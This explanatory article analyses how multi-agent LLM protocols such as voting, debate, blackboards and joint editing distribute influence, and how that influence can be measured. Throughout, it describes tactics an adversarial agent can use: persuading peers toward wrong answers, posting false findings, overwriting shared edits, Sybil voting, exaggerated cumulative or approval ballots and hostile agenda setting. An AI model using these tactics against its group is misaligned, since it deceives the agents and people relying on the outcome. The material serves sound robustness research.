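# How interaction protocols shape the influence of single agents in multi-agent AI systems

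## What is an interaction protocol, and why does it affect who gets their way?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads a text and produces more text in reply. In current AI research, an agent is a language model running in a loop. It receives a goal in words, plans a step, carries it out (by running code or searching files, for example), observes the result and plans again. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) describes the typical workflow in much the same way. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange information while they work on a common task. The agents may run on different models or on copies of one model. In *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, Becker (2024) gave copies of a single model different expert roles and had them discuss a question.

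People build such groups for several reasons. A group can divide up text that is too long for a single agent to take in at once. Agents that start from different views may catch one another's mistakes. Many agents can also work in parallel. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier effort by dozens of agents and a human researcher had taken 11 days, though the larger team started with 47 lemmas from that first proof.

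*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the evidence for these gains as mixed and highly dependent on the task. In *DeliberationBench*, Kaushal and Singh (2026) compared three forms of deliberation with simply picking the best response from a pool of model outputs. Over 270 questions, picking the best response had a win rate of 82.5%, while the best form of deliberation had a win rate of 13.8%. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when one treats another as a tool, sending a defined request and receiving a defined result, but they struggle when they have to deal with one another as peers without a clear hierarchy.

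An interaction protocol is the set of rules that a group of peer agents uses to get from many opinions to a single answer. (Engineers also use "protocol" for the standard formats in which agents exchange messages. Those standards specify how a message travels, but not who may send it, when, or what the group does with it.) An interaction protocol helps determine each agent's influence, which is how much the group's outcome changes when that agent's position or behaviour changes and everything else stays the same.

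People who studied committees knew long before language models existed that procedure can settle an outcome. Plott and Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its aircraft by majority vote, and they had both preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling the agenda alone. Something similar holds for AI agents. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) set up debates between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The stronger model's answer prevailed less often when it spoke last, even though the models, the questions and the other rules stayed the same.

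### The five rules

A protocol must specify who acts when, what each agent sees, what each agent may change, how the group arrives at its outcome, and when the process stops. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) presents a discussion protocol as a short program that includes all five rules. Every agent starts with its own private observations, and the agents speak in a fixed order. On its turn, an agent reads the whole dialogue so far, adds an utterance and names its current proposal, but it cannot change what others wrote. After each utterance, the program checks whether the group has made a decision. If so, it returns the current proposal. If the discussion reaches the turn limit first, it returns nothing.

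Each of these rules has other settings, and changing a setting can move influence from one agent to another. Agents may act in turn, all at once, or when a moderator calls on them. A protocol may also make one action wait for another. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), the agents of several simulated users put together a shared food order. An agent that places the order before reading its messages can decide the meal for people whose wishes it hasn't read. Blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages fixed more failed orders than running the task again did.

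*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes discussion software with a simple setting for what each agent sees. In one option, every agent reads everything. In another, each agent reads only the previous agent's answer, so it misses anything that answer leaves out. In a third, the agents can talk only to a moderator, the only agent that sees all the messages. This makes the moderator a hub, because all communication between the others passes through it, and it can slant what it passes on.

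The third rule covers everything from an agent's own ballot to every agent's full work, as well as the length of contributions. Becker found that an agent that writes long contributions can monopolise a discussion, particularly when the task is to summarise a text. A protocol that sets no limit on length allows this. Becker's agents all ran on Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024.

The decision rule then turns the agents' final positions into one outcome. Kaesberg's software offers simple votes, votes in which each agent spreads up to 25 points over the answers, and consensus rules that require half, two thirds or all of the agents to agree. If all must agree, a single agent can hold up the decision. The software also offers a judge, an agent that reads the others' contributions and decides alone, so an agent has to convince only the judge to get its way.

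A stopping rule can let one agent decide the outcome because of its place in the discussion. In one protocol in *MASBench* (2026), two agents with different pieces of evidence question each other until either proposes a final answer, which ends the dialogue. Either agent can therefore settle the matter alone by answering first, even if the other still has evidence to report. Kaesberg's voting groups discuss a tie for another round and vote again, but if they reach the maximum number of rounds without a decision, the first agent's solution stands. Becker's groups need unanimous agreement at first and later only a majority, and if they haven't agreed after seven turns, they use the latest draft. Deadlock therefore favours the first agent in Kaesberg's system and the last writer in Becker's, regardless of who is right.

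Some evidence indicates that the rules of discussion matter less than all this suggests. Becker compared four arrangements of turns and visibility and found similar task performance, though agreement was slower where agents saw less. But similar performance doesn't rule out differences in influence. Becker's agents were copies of one model, and when agents are about equally good, whose answer wins may make little difference to the score. When Xu and colleagues mixed strong and weak models, the speaking order changed both the stronger model's influence and the group's accuracy.

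### One agent against four

Suppose five agents must choose between two answers to a question, one right and one wrong. Four are honest, so each backs the answer it thinks is right, though it may be mistaken. The fifth is adversarial, meaning it follows the protocol but works for an outcome other than the group's goal. Here, it always backs the wrong answer. What it can do depends on the protocol.

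Voting gives the adversarial agent the least opportunity to influence the result. Each agent answers without seeing the other answers and controls only its own vote. The majority answer wins, and the process ends once the votes are counted. The adversarial agent can add one vote for the wrong answer, but this changes the result only if the four honest agents are split two against two. Its vote is then pivotal, meaning that it decides the outcome given the other votes. If three or four honest agents have the right answer, the group still gets it right.

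In synchronous debate, all agents answer at once, read one another's answers and then answer again, for a set number of rounds. Each agent still controls only its own statements, and a majority of the final answers usually decides the outcome. The adversarial agent cannot influence the honest agents' first answers, because no one has read anything yet, but it can argue from the second round on. Each honest agent it persuades moves a vote from the right answer to the wrong one, so persuading even one can affect the result more than the adversarial agent's own vote. The adversarial agent also never revises its answer, while the honest agents are open to argument and may revise theirs.

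In sequential debate, also called round-robin, the agents speak one after another, and each has read what came before. Xu and colleagues point out that only the first answer is independent of the rest. If the adversarial agent speaks first, all four honest agents read the case for the wrong answer before committing to an answer. If it speaks last, it can read all four arguments and target the weakest, and in the final round no agent replies to it.

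Agents that use a blackboard communicate only by posting entries to a shared workspace and reading what is there, an arrangement that goes back to speech-recognition programs of the 1970s. Often there is no fixed order, and an agent acts when it finds something on the board that it can add to. The work stops when the board holds a solution or time runs out, and some rule or agent takes the outcome from the board. The adversarial agent can post a false finding that implies the wrong answer and let the honest agents draw that conclusion, so it need not argue for the answer itself. If entries do not name their authors, the honest agents cannot tell whether the findings they rely on all came from the same source.

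In joint editing, the agents change the same text or code, and its final state is the outcome, possibly without a vote. Suppose the five agents keep their answer and their reasons for it in one document. The adversarial agent can replace the right answer with the wrong one, and if its edit is the last, the wrong answer stands even though the other four agents reject it. The honest agents can change it back only if they notice the edit and still have a turn. A protocol can reduce this risk by requiring a second agent to approve each change, which in effect adds a small vote.

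Real systems combine these protocols, and debate followed by a vote is common. By default, Kaesberg's voting groups discuss for three rounds before anyone casts a ballot. The vote limits what the adversarial agent can do with its own ballot, but it doesn't undo the agent's influence on the other four during the debate.

The team that Martin describes used a more elaborate mixture of protocols. A lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database, which served as a blackboard. They wrote proofs on separate branches and asked to merge them into a shared main version, where a grader checked them. A saboteur among the helpers could have claimed tasks and left them undone, or posted misleading notes, but a false proof should have failed the check however many agents believed it. Few questions outside mathematics and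 software can be checked this way, and without such a check a group has to rely on its members' judgement of one another.

### Deserved and undeserved influence

In the reverse case, four agents have made the same mistake, and the fifth has the right answer because it has read a document that the others have not. A protocol that only counts ballots and allots turns cannot take account of why the fifth agent disagrees, so it gives that agent the same single ballot, turns and access to the board as it gave the adversarial one.

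An agent's influence is deserved to the extent that it comes from relevant information or reasoning that the group would otherwise lack. Influence from any other source is undeserved, such as speaking early, writing a long message, holding a central place in the communication network, refusing to change an answer, or making a false claim that the other agents cannot check. Whether influence is deserved does not depend on whether the agent is honest or adversarial, since an honest agent that speaks first and is wrong can still mislead the group.

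Minimizing every agent's influence limits the harm a saboteur can do, but it also limits how much any agent's knowledge can improve the answer. In the extreme case, the answer is fixed in advance and no agent can make it worse or better. The best evidence that less extreme designs have a milder form of this defect comes from *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026). In the study, teams of four agents, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck or a crash on the moon. The teams talked for four rounds and then voted.

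In some teams, one member had the experts' reasoning about every item. On the shipwreck task, these teams made errors 56% larger than that member made alone. Telling the team who the expert was did not help; the errors were then 59% larger, a difference well within the noise. In the transcripts, the other agents treated the expert's ranking as one opinion among several and proposed a compromise, which may explain the teams' poor results. On two of the three tasks that Pappu and colleagues analysed, teams that compromised more fell further short of their expert. The shortfall also grew with team size.

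In other teams, one member had the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the result. These teams did almost as well as teams without a saboteur. Pappu and colleagues suspect that averaging explains both findings, because it weakens the influence of good and bad outliers alike, but they did not test this mechanism directly. The explanation also fits rankings better than it fits the five agents above, because a right answer and a wrong one can't be averaged.

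Yet teams lose good answers on questions of that kind too. Pappu and colleagues gave questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, to mixed teams of stronger models drawn from a pool that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The teams scored 28%, while a team that always followed a member with the right answer would have scored 47.5%. Telling the agents which of them was strongest on each question did help here, raising the score to 36%.

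Changing the agents' attitude runs into the same difficulty as changing the rules. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents, reports that making agents more sceptical suppressed correct dissent, while keeping them open made them easier to manipulate. No single level of trust solved both problems. Designers need a protocol under which good reasons influence the group more than bad ones, which is much harder to build than one that limits every agent's influence. Pappu and colleagues did not test the hardest case, because their teams with a saboteur had no expert. With both present, the other agents would have had to work out which of two confident outliers to follow.

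## How can one agent's influence be measured?

An agent's influence depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. To measure it, an experimenter runs a group on a set of questions, changes one agent, runs the group again on the same questions and compares the outcomes. The other agents keep the same models, instructions and places in the protocol, but they can still react to the change, because an agent that persuades the others affects the outcome just as much as one that casts the deciding vote. Language models can also give different answers when nothing has changed, so the experimenter has to repeat both runs before attributing a difference to the change.

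An agent's influence can be measured by changing the agent, but different kinds of change give different results. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) took teams running on GPT-5.4 and removed agents, gave them a different model or rewrote their instructions. They scored how evenly importance was spread across the agents, with 1 meaning that all mattered equally. On a planning task, teams with a central coordinator scored 0.58 when agents were removed and 0.93 when their model was changed. Removal makes a coordinator look all-important because the team can't run without one, whatever the quality of its decisions. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that removing an agent also changes what every later agent reads. Replacing an honest agent with an adversarial one avoids some of these problems because the group keeps its size and structure.

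Asking a language model to predict how the team would perform without the agent takes less compute than actually running the team without it. Lu and colleagues found that these predictions disagreed with real runs in 30% to 52% of cases on the planning task, mostly because the model predicted success where the team failed.

The experimenter must also decide what state the other agents are in when the change happens. Lu and colleagues cover the options with one formula:

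influence of agent i = sum over all S of w(S) × (ν(S and i) − ν(S))

Here S is a set of other agents that the experimenter has also changed, ν is the average outcome with those changes in place, and w(S) is the weight given to that case. The leave-one-out method puts all the weight on the case in which the experimenter has changed no other agent. It takes little computation, but it misses the influence of agents that can stand in for each other. In one of the teams, two agents had the same role, and removing either one made almost no difference while the other remained. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, averages over all possible sets and so gives both agents some credit.

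### Winning disagreements

The simplest measure counts how often an agent gets its way. In their debates between one strong model and two copies of a weaker one, Xu and colleagues first had each model answer every question alone. They then kept the questions on which the solo answers differed and the debate ended on one of the two. On those questions:

influence of the strong agent = debates that ended on the strong model's answer ÷ debates that ended on either model's answer

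Suppose a strong model and a weak model disagree on 50 questions when each answers alone. The group then adopts the strong model's answer on 27, the weak model's on 18 and a third answer on 5. Leaving out those 5, the strong model's influence is 27 ÷ 45, or 60%, and the weak model's is 40%. The measure uses solo answers because an agent that speaks second in the debate may already have copied the first speaker.

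Only about 45% of the questions met both conditions. The measure misses cases where an agent steers the group to a third answer. The percentage also mixes influence with correctness, because the weaker agents might have reached the strong model's answer on a second attempt without hearing it. The difference in this percentage between two speaking orders is more informative than either percentage alone, because the models and questions are the same in both.

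Giving the stronger agent more influence doesn't always make the group more accurate. When Xu and colleagues told the strong agent to be less agreeable, it won 68.4% of the disagreements and the group got 68.1% of all questions right. When they also told the weak agents to be more agreeable, the strong agent won 71.4% of the disagreements, but the group's accuracy fell to 67.2%.

### Harmful revisions and flips

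Another approach is to watch what the honest agents do after they have read the others' answers. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, ran synchronous debates with three agents and five rounds. They compared each honest agent's first answer with its second and calculated two rates:

revision rate = answers changed ÷ all answers

harmful-revision rate = changes that end in a wrong answer ÷ all changes

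The word "harmful" is a little broad here, since it includes a change from one wrong answer to another. A third measure, the flip rate, covers the whole debate. It starts from the questions that every honest agent got right at first:

flip rate = questions on which at least one honest agent ends up wrong ÷ questions that all honest agents got right at first

These measures can give very different results. Nilayam and colleagues gave hard mathematics problems to three copies of Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, and then instructed one copy to argue for a wrong answer. The table shows how the honest agents behaved in each case. Its third row is the product of the first two.

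| Measure | All three agents honest | One agent adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Revision rate | 21.8% | 38.5% |
| Harmful-revision rate | 89.1% | 87.2% |
| Harmful revisions as a share of all answers | 19.4% | 33.6% |
| Flip rate | 13.6% | 30.8% |

The harmful-revision rate, the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer, stayed about the same with an adversarial agent present, so by that measure alone the agent did no damage. But the agent made the others change their answers far more often, and the rate stayed flat because bad changes and total changes grew together. The rate also had little room to rise. Even among honest agents, about nine changes in ten ended in a wrong answer, so an adversarial agent could have raised it by 11 points at most. These agents were right only about two times in five, so many of their changes could replace one wrong answer with another.

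The flip rate avoids this ceiling but has two limitations. It leaves out every question that an honest agent got wrong at the start, so it misses the effect of an adversarial agent that stops the others from correcting their mistakes. It also depends on the number of honest agents, because a mistake by one of them is enough for a flip. The all-honest group had three honest agents and the other group had two, so the two flip rates in the table don't cover quite the same questions.

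Final accuracy can also hide influence. When Nilayam and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1, the two honest agents finished with 1,173 correct answers whether the third agent was honest or adversarial. But 156 answers were correct in only one of the two conditions, 78 in each. The adversarial agent may not have caused all 156 differences, since some would probably appear between any two runs.

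### Overriding a correct answer

One way to separate influence from random changes is to give an agent a second attempt without any message from the others. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, did this for the simplest possible exchange, in which one agent sends its draft to another, which gives the final answer. The receiver also had the evidence it needed, such as the relevant passages or a description of a database. It first answered each question three times without the draft, and the question counted as solvable if it was right at least twice. The measure is then:

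override rate = solvable questions that the receiver gets wrong after reading the draft ÷ all solvable questions

Across five receiving models and five sets of questions, the rate was 11%. The control, a second attempt without a draft, suggests that the drafts caused most of this. When GPT-4o-mini wrote database queries, 17 correct answers turned wrong after it read a draft, compared with 2 when it tried again without one.

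Gong and colleagues also tested whether the receiver was following the draft's conclusion. They reversed that conclusion but kept the draft's citations and step-by-step format, and they left the receiver's evidence unchanged. A receiver that relies on its own evidence should give the same answer as before. In all 11 combinations of model and question set, accuracy fell when they made a correct conclusion wrong and rose when they corrected a wrong one. In a stricter version, they changed only the final answer and one sentence stating it. This had a statistically significant effect in four of nine combinations, so the draft's reasoning seems to account for part of its influence. The stricter version is close to an ideal test of influence because almost nothing differs between the two runs except one agent's position.

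The override rate counts only harm, but a draft can also correct a receiver that would otherwise have been wrong. Gong and colleagues found that accuracy was on average only 0.6 percentage points lower with the draft than without it, because help and harm nearly cancelled out. This average therefore understates how much the drafts influenced the receivers. The design also covers only a single message, so it can't show how influence builds up over several rounds.

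### Inertia and conformity

Flip rates and override rates need a correct answer to compare with, and many questions don't have one. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2026), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate 1,000 personal disputes from the online forum Reddit. The agents chose among five verdicts on who was to blame. To describe how they chose, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a multinomial model, a statistical model for choices among several options. It gives each verdict v a score:

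score(v) = θ(v) + φ(v) + α × (1 if the agent chose v in the last round, otherwise 0) + γ₁ × (times v came up in earlier rounds) + γ₂ × (times v has come up in this round)

θ(v) is the agent's general preference for verdict v, and φ(v) is the particular dispute's effect on that verdict's score. The coefficient α measures inertia, the agent's tendency to repeat itself, while γ₁ and γ₂ measure conformity. The probability of a verdict is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the five verdicts' scores. Inertia therefore multiplies the odds of repeating a verdict by e^α.

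Choosing a verdict in the previous round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it again by 8.3. Hearing one other agent give that verdict earlier in the same round multiplied the odds by 9.2, so another agent's verdict had about as much influence as GPT-4.1's own previous one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, hearing another agent's verdict multiplied the odds by only 1.03.

These coefficients measure how readily an agent gives way to others, but not how much it influences them. The statistical model weights every verdict equally, regardless of who gave it or how good the argument was, so the coefficients can't be used to tell persuasion from copying. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once. They found that the size of the coefficients changed when they added further terms, although the differences between agents largely remained. The ranking of the agents is therefore more reliable than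 any single coefficient.

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, measure the other side of the exchange. An agent earns credit whenever another agent moves closer to the position it held in the previous round. The credit is larger if the agent that moved gave good reasons, as scored by a language model. Each agent's credit divided by the total is its share p, and the shares give one number for the group:

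influence asymmetry = 1 − H(p) ÷ log A, where H(p) = −(sum of p × log p over all agents)

A is the number of agents. The result is 0 if all agents have equal credit and 1 if one agent has all of it. Human readers who compared pairs of debates preferred the one with less asymmetry in 65% to 76% of cases, depending on the topic and the models. But credit is based only on who moved towards whom, without a comparison run, so an agent earns it even if the others moved for reasons of their own or because a third agent had argued for the same position.

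### Share of the average opinion

If opinions are numbers, such as probabilities or ratings, it is possible to calculate how much of the group's final average comes from each agent. The usual tool is the Friedkin–Johnsen model from the social sciences, in which agents repeatedly mix one another's opinions with their own starting views. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) gives it in this form:

y(t+1) = (I − Θ) W y(t) + Θ y(0)

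The list y(t) holds everyone's opinion in round t. The matrix W contains the weight that each agent gives to each opinion in the group, Θ contains each agent's stubbornness on a scale from 0 to 1, and I is the identity matrix. If every agent can affect every other, directly or through others, and at least one is stubborn to some degree, the opinions settle at:

y(∞) = V y(0), where V = (I − (I − Θ)W)⁻¹ Θ

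Every final opinion is then a weighted average of the starting opinions. An agent's share of the outcome is the average weight on its starting opinion, or the mean of its column in V. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) shows that this share also equals the change in the group's final average when the agent's starting opinion moves by one unit. The share is therefore a counterfactual measure if the model describes the agents correctly.

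In a simple example, four honest agents start at 0 and an adversarial agent always stays at 1. Each honest agent has a stubbornness of 0.5 and, when it listens to the group, gives the adversarial agent a quarter of the weight. An honest agent's final opinion x therefore satisfies x = 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.75x), so x = 0.2. The group's average is 0.36, so the adversarial agent has a share of 36%, compared with 20% if all five agents had counted equally. If the honest agents' stubbornness falls to 0.1, they end up at 0.69 and the adversarial agent's share rises to 75%.

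These two cases would look very different under a vote. If each agent votes for 0 or 1, whichever is closer to its opinion, the adversarial agent has no effect on the result in the first case, where it loses four to one, and determines the result in the second, where it wins unanimously. Its share of the average roughly doubles between the two cases.

It is also uncertain how well the Friedkin–Johnsen model fits language models. Abedini and colleagues found a close match across several model families, but *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) found that agents also have biases unrelated to anyone's starting opinion, which the Friedkin–Johnsen model leaves out. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making a tenth of a population stubborn hardly moved its average opinion, but with a small Qwen model it cut the proportion of runs that reached consensus from 90.7%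 to 16.7%. Measuring influence by an agent's share of the average opinion would miss this effect on consensus.

### Casting the deciding vote

Where a vote decides the outcome, the natural test is to change one ballot. A voter's influence is then the probability that it is pivotal, which for one of five agents is the probability that the other four split evenly. If each of those four is right with probability p, independently of the rest, then:

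probability of being pivotal = 6 × p² × (1 − p)²

The 6 is the number of ways to choose which two are right. The probability is 37.5% if the others guess at random, 15% if each is right 80% of the time, and 5% if each is right 90% of the time.

The Banzhaf index measures how often one voter's vote would change the outcome if every combination of the other votes were equally likely, so it depends only on the voting rule. The Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to voting, is the share of all possible orders of voters in which adding a given voter turns a losing side into a winning one. With five equal voters, each has an index of one fifth. Neither index is necessarily proportional to the number of votes held. If three voters have 49, 49 and 2 votes and a decision needs 51, any two of them can pass it, so all three score the same on both indices.

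The formula above assumes that agents make mistakes independently. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so the true probability of being pivotal can be higher or lower than the formula gives. A bigger problem is that this probability measures only the effect of an agent's own ballot. Suppose an adversarial agent persuades the other four to vote for the wrong answer. The vote is five to zero, so the agent's own ballot makes no difference and its probability of being pivotal is zero, even though it decided the outcome. The measure therefore suits votes without discussion. When agents talk before voting, the experimenter has to change what one agent says and rerun the whole debate to measure its influence.

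### Comparing protocols fairly

To test whether one protocol gives a single agent more influence than another protocol does, an experimenter should change only the protocol, keeping the models and their instructions the same. *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality* (2026), for example, compared three forms of debate using the same prompts, inputs and text-generation settings. The questions must also be the same, because a measure that is near its ceiling on hard questions may have plenty of room to rise on easy ones.

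Measures of one agent's influence need to account for group size, because an equal share is a third of the outcome in a group of three and a fifth in a group of five. Without this adjustment, a protocol tested on larger groups would seem to limit individual agents' influence better than it does.

The groups also need the same budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested debates among small language models with three agents and three rounds. The debates beat a single agent by 3 to 7 percentage points on three of four tasks, but they had no advantage over a majority vote of nine independent answers, which used a similar budget. Groups with the same token limit may still use different amounts. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), every protocol could generate up to 960 tokens per question,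 but debate used more of them than a three-way vote did on some question sets.

The size of the budget can decide which method looks better. *PACE* (2026) describes experiments by Tran and Kiela in which debate beat single agents by about 8 points with 100 tokens for thinking, though that limit cut off the reasoning of both. With 1,000 tokens or more, single agents led by 2 to 4 points. It is therefore safer to compare methods at several budgets than at one. The limit on each agent matters too. Nilayam and colleagues gave their adversarial agent the same limit as the honest agents so that it couldn't gain influence just by writing more.

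Finally, the adversarial agent should start with the same information under each protocol. The attacker that Abedini and colleagues describe knows the group's goal and at least part of the protocol, but not the other agents' private instructions, their starting views or who is connected to whom. Nilayam and colleagues usually gave their adversarial agent a specific wrong answer, made by altering the correct one. This is a considerable advantage, because an adversarial agent without that information might argue for the right answer by mistake. The comparison should still include what the protocol lets an agent learn during the discussion. For example, the last speaker in a sequential debate may be able to read everyone else's arguments first.

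## How far does voting limit a single agent?

In a vote without prior discussion, an agent can influence the outcome only through its own ballot. Suppose again that five agents choose between a right and a wrong answer, and that each honest agent is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. A majority of five honest agents is then right 83.7% of the time. If an adversarial agent that always votes for the wrong answer replaces one of them, at least three of the four honest agents must be right, and the group's accuracy falls to 65.2%, below the 70% of a single honest agent.

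The loss is 18.5 percentage points, and it depends on two things happening together. First, the other four agents must split two against two, so that the fifth vote is pivotal. The probability of this is 6 × 0.7² × 0.3² = 0.2646. Second, the honest agent that used to cast the fifth vote must have been right on that question, because otherwise the group would have been wrong anyway. The probability of this is 0.7, so:

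loss of accuracy = 0.2646 × 0.7 = 0.185

Most of the loss comes from the fifth agent voting against the right answer, not from the group having one fewer honest vote. If the fifth agent didn't vote and a coin toss broke ties, the group would still be right 78.4% of the time.

A larger group limits the adversarial agent much more, because an even split among the others becomes less likely:

| Group size | All agents honest | One agent adversarial | Loss (points) |
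|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78.4% | 49.0% | 29.4 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 65.2% | 18.5 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 85.0% | 7.2 |
| 21 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 2.2 |

The loss also depends on how accurate the honest agents are. In a group of five, it is greatest, at 20.7 points, when each honest agent is right 60% of the time. It falls to 4.4 points when each is right 90% of the time.

Voting limits an expert in the same way. If the fifth agent is always right, the group's accuracy rises from 83.7% to 91.6%. The group would do better by following the expert, because the expert's vote decides the outcome only when the other four are evenly split.

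### What weakens the limit

These figures assume that the honest agents make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that two of the four honest agents are copies of one model, the other two are copies of another, and copies always agree. The four now split evenly whenever the two models disagree, which raises the probability of an even split from 0.2646 to 0.42. With an adversarial fifth agent, the group is right only if both models are, or 49% of the time, the same as a group of three with one adversarial agent. If all four honest agents are copies of a single model and always agree, the adversarial agent can never change the outcome, but the group is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single honest agent.

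In practice, copies of the same model fall somewhere between full independence and full agreement. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) gave three copies of Llama 3, a 2024 model, different expert roles and had them discuss yes-or-no questions. Their final answers had an average similarity of 0.888 out of a maximum of 1. When the agents first answered alone and then saw only one another's solutions, similarity fell to 0.845 and average accuracy rose from 58.3% to 65.7%. These similarity scores are only weak evidence about shared mistakes, because two answers can use similar words and reach opposite conclusions.

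One party may also control several votes. An adversarial party with two of the five votes loses only if all three honest agents are right, so the group's accuracy falls to 34.3%. With three votes, the party always wins. Security researchers call creating extra identities for this purpose a Sybil attack, and it is easy where anyone can start another copy of an agent. A protocol can guard against it by counting votes per owner instead of per agent. That doesn't help if several owners' agents run on the same model and someone has tampered with it.

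When there are more than two possible answers, many groups use plurality voting, in which the answer with the most votes wins even without a majority. Suppose each honest agent is right 40% of the time and every mistaken agent gives a different wrong answer. Two votes for the right answer are then enough to win, and five honest agents succeed 71.5% of the time if they break ties at random. Replacing one of them with an adversarial agent that votes for a wrong answer of its own lowers this to 59.4%. If the adversarial agent sees the other ballots before it votes, it can instead vote for the same answer as a mistaken honest agent, which lowers the group's accuracy to 35.2%.

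Secret and simultaneous ballots take this option away from the adversarial agent. Voting in sequence can also change how honest voters behave, at least among people. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports paired experiments, under both majority and unanimity rules, in which juries that voted one after another behaved significantly differently from juries that voted all at once.

### Control over the options

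An agent that decides what the group votes on, or in what order, can have far more influence than its ballot gives it. Suppose five agents choose among plans A, B and C, with these preferences:

- two agents prefer A to B and B to C
- two agents prefer B to C and C to A
- one agent prefers C to A and A to B

A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so every plan loses to one of the others. If the group votes on two plans at a time, the plan that is introduced last wins. The agent whose favourite is C can therefore get it by having the group vote on A against B first. A wins that vote and then loses to C, although four of the five agents prefer B to C.

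This works if the others vote sincerely, meaning that in each vote they back whichever of the two plans they prefer. Agents that think ahead would notice that A would lose to C but B would beat C. The two agents whose favourite is A would then vote for B in the first vote, and B would win overall. But an agenda setter that expects this can start with B against C. The others know that B would lose to A in the next vote and C would beat A, so the first vote is in effect a choice between A and C, and C wins.

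*Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* describes a large theoretical literature in which an agenda setter has nearly dictatorial power when voters are sincere but much less when they are strategic. That literature covers only one type of agenda, the amendment agenda. Real committees and legislatures often use other types, and when these are allowed, the agenda influences the outcome more, even if everyone votes strategically.

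Experiments provide some support for this. Plott and Levine's flying club chose its aircraft using an agenda the two had promoted, but its members might have made the same choice under a different one. Levine and Plott (1977) therefore ran laboratory experiments to find out how much the agenda had contributed. They found that the agenda can sometimes settle a decision by itself, but *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* leaves open how wide the range of such cases is and exactly why the agenda has this influence.

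AI agents that vote sincerely, for whatever they think is best, should be especially vulnerable to a hostile agenda setter. In many systems, each agent also sets part of the agenda. Kaesberg and colleagues gave their agents a ballot that listed every agent's final answer. An adversarial agent in such a group of three has one vote but also writes one of the options, which it can make persuasive. Kaesberg and colleagues found that correct-looking answers with some false statements easily tricked the voters.

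The order in which options are listed can also affect how language models vote, according to experiments by Yang and colleagues that Kaesberg recounts. Showing each agent the options in a different random order should stop whoever writes the list from exploiting this.

### What one agent can force or block

Requiring more votes for a decision makes it harder for one agent to force a wrong answer but easier for it to block a right one. The table shows this for the same five agents. They vote once, and each honest agent is right 70% of the time.

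| Votes needed | Fifth agent | Right answer | Wrong answer | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | Honest | 83.7% | 16.3% | 0% |
| 3 of 5 | Adversarial | 65.2% | 34.8% | 0% |
| 4 of 5 | Honest | 52.8% | 3.1% | 44.1% |
| 4 of 5 | Adversarial | 24.0% | 8.4% | 67.6% |
| 5 of 5 | Honest | 16.8% | 0.2% | 83.0% |
| 5 of 5 | Adversarial | 0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |

Unanimity gives every agent a veto. The adversarial agent can block the right answer every time, but it can get a wrong answer adopted only if all four honest agents make the same mistake. The power of this veto depends on what happens after a deadlock. If the group keeps its previous decision, the veto favours any agent that prefers that decision. If the first agent's answer stands, that agent can impose its answer by rejecting every alternative.

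A single ballot can have more influence under rules that let agents express more than a first choice. Under approval voting, for example, an agent can vote for as many answers as it likes. If the four honest agents approve both answers and the adversarial agent approves only the wrong one, the wrong answer wins by five votes to four.

Language models seem prone to approving many answers at once. Kaesberg and colleagues found that their agents often approved every answer. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 59% of approval votes ended without an agreed solution, so the first agent's answer stood. Groups using approval voting answered 43.0% of these questions correctly, compared with 53.3% for groups in which each agent voted for one answer. All the agents were honest, but a single agent that approved only its preferred answer could probably have broken many of the ties in its own favour.

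Cumulative voting gives more influence to agents that exaggerate their preferences. Suppose five agents each have 25 points to distribute between two answers. Four are honest but not quite sure, so each gives 15 points to the right answer and 10 to the wrong one, for totals of 60 and 40. The fifth agent is adversarial and puts all 25 of its points on the wrong answer, which wins by 65 to 60 even though four of the five agents preferred the right one.

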